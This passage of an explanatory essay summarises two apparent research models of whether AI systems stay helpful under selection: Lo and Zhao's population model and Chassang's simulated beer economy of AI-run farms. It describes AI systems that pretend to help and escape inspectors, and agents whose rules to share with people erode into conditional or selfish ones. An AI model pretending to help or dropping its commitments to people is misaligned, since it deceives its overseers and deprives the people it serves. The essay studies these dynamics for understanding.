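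People may also stop checking which systems deserve their support. Checking takes effort, but if it makes AI systems more helpful, even people who never check benefit, so it is a public good. In the model, people who don't check do better than people who do, so checking dies out. It can survive if those who check keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people already check, because a few people checking has no effect on how AI systems behave.

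Customers often have a personal reason to check what they buy, because someone who compares cafés gets better coffee. But someone who checks whether an AI system is good for humanity gets only a tiny part of the benefit, much like someone who boycotts a polluter.

#### When some help is too little

Selection may favour some helping but not enough for people to survive. If failures are at 2% and helping puts a system at a 10% disadvantage, the insurance is worth at most 20%. Systems would then help only a fifth of the time, even with perfect judgement and complete dependence on people. In the model, unhelpful activity harms people more as AI systems become more numerous.

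One of Lo and Zhao's simulations used different numbers and required systems to help at least 32% of the time. They ran it 1,000 times from the same starting point, changing only when the failures happened. In 52% of runs, helping rose above the required level within ten human generations, after which the human population kept growing. Of the two runs they describe, the one that went well had five failures in the first human generation, while the one that went badly had one. The failures held back the AI population, which gave people time to become numerous enough to matter to the AI systems.

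In the model, AI systems that can't restore themselves at all can't drive humanity to extinction, even when they help too little. As the human population shrinks, people restore fewer systems, so the AI population collapses and the human population recovers.

Punishing unhelpful systems can work, but harsher penalties aren't always better. Suppose helping slows a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help slows it by 15%, and human inspectors wrongly judge helpful systems to be unhelpful 10% of the time but never catch pretenders. If the penalty cuts growth by 30%, helpful systems grow faster than pretenders. If it cuts growth by 90%, pretenders grow faster, because inspectors sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake.

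Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody has measured most of these quantities in real AI systems. The model also simplifies how AI systems change. Today, developers decide what to train and which models to copy, and they can choose a helpful model for reasons other than its growth.

### Can AI agents make each other serve people?

AI agents might keep producing for people if each refused to deal with any agent that didn't. Chassang's *Interactive Alignment* (2026) tests this in a simulated economy where people control nothing except the agents' original rules.

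The economy has 100 farms, each run by an AI agent using one of OpenAI's models. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm has to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. It can send the beer to people or use it to expand. In each of 100 rounds, 40 farms close and new ones take their place. A farm that invests more in expansion is more likely to win the new farms, which inherit its rules. The agents also revise their rules after each round, and a random rewrite sometimes replaces one of them.

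Chassang compared four sets of starting rules. All four required farms to send at least half of their beer to people, though the last allowed less when a trading partner didn't share. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Starting rules | Share of beer sent to people | Amount sent | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with people | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
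| Also refuse to trade with farms that aren't equally selective | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| As above, but less strict when sharing is low | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Refusing to trade helped, but sharing declined under all four sets of rules. In the last twenty rounds, sharing averaged about 6% under the first three. Many farms' own rules still mentioned people, but those rules had become weaker or conditional, or had been partly displaced by advice about seeds and growth. Chassang compares this to companies whose official principles stay public-spirited while competition rewards something else.

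A simple calculation shows why strict rules can collapse. Suppose some farms give away half their beer and trade only with each other, so selfish farms can trade only among themselves. If a third of farms are selfish, a sharing farm finds a partner two thirds of the time and keeps half its beer, while a selfish farm finds one a third of the time and keeps all of it. Both kinds then grow equally fast. If selfish farms make up more than a third, they take over, and sharing farms can't win the economy back unless they make up more than two thirds.

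The most successful rules were designed to avoid this trap by relaxing when few other farms were sharing, so that sharers wouldn't die out. But agents that follow such rules help people less when few other agents are helping them. Even these rules eroded, perhaps because a random change is much more likely to weaken a promise to people than to restore one.

The farms could also read each other's rules before trading, whereas a real company might hide its AI agents' instructions or ignore the ones it publishes. The approach depends on farms needing each other. A farm that grew both barley and hops could brew alone, so no other farm could punish it by refusing to trade. A steel company that built its own mining robots would be equally hard to punish in this way.
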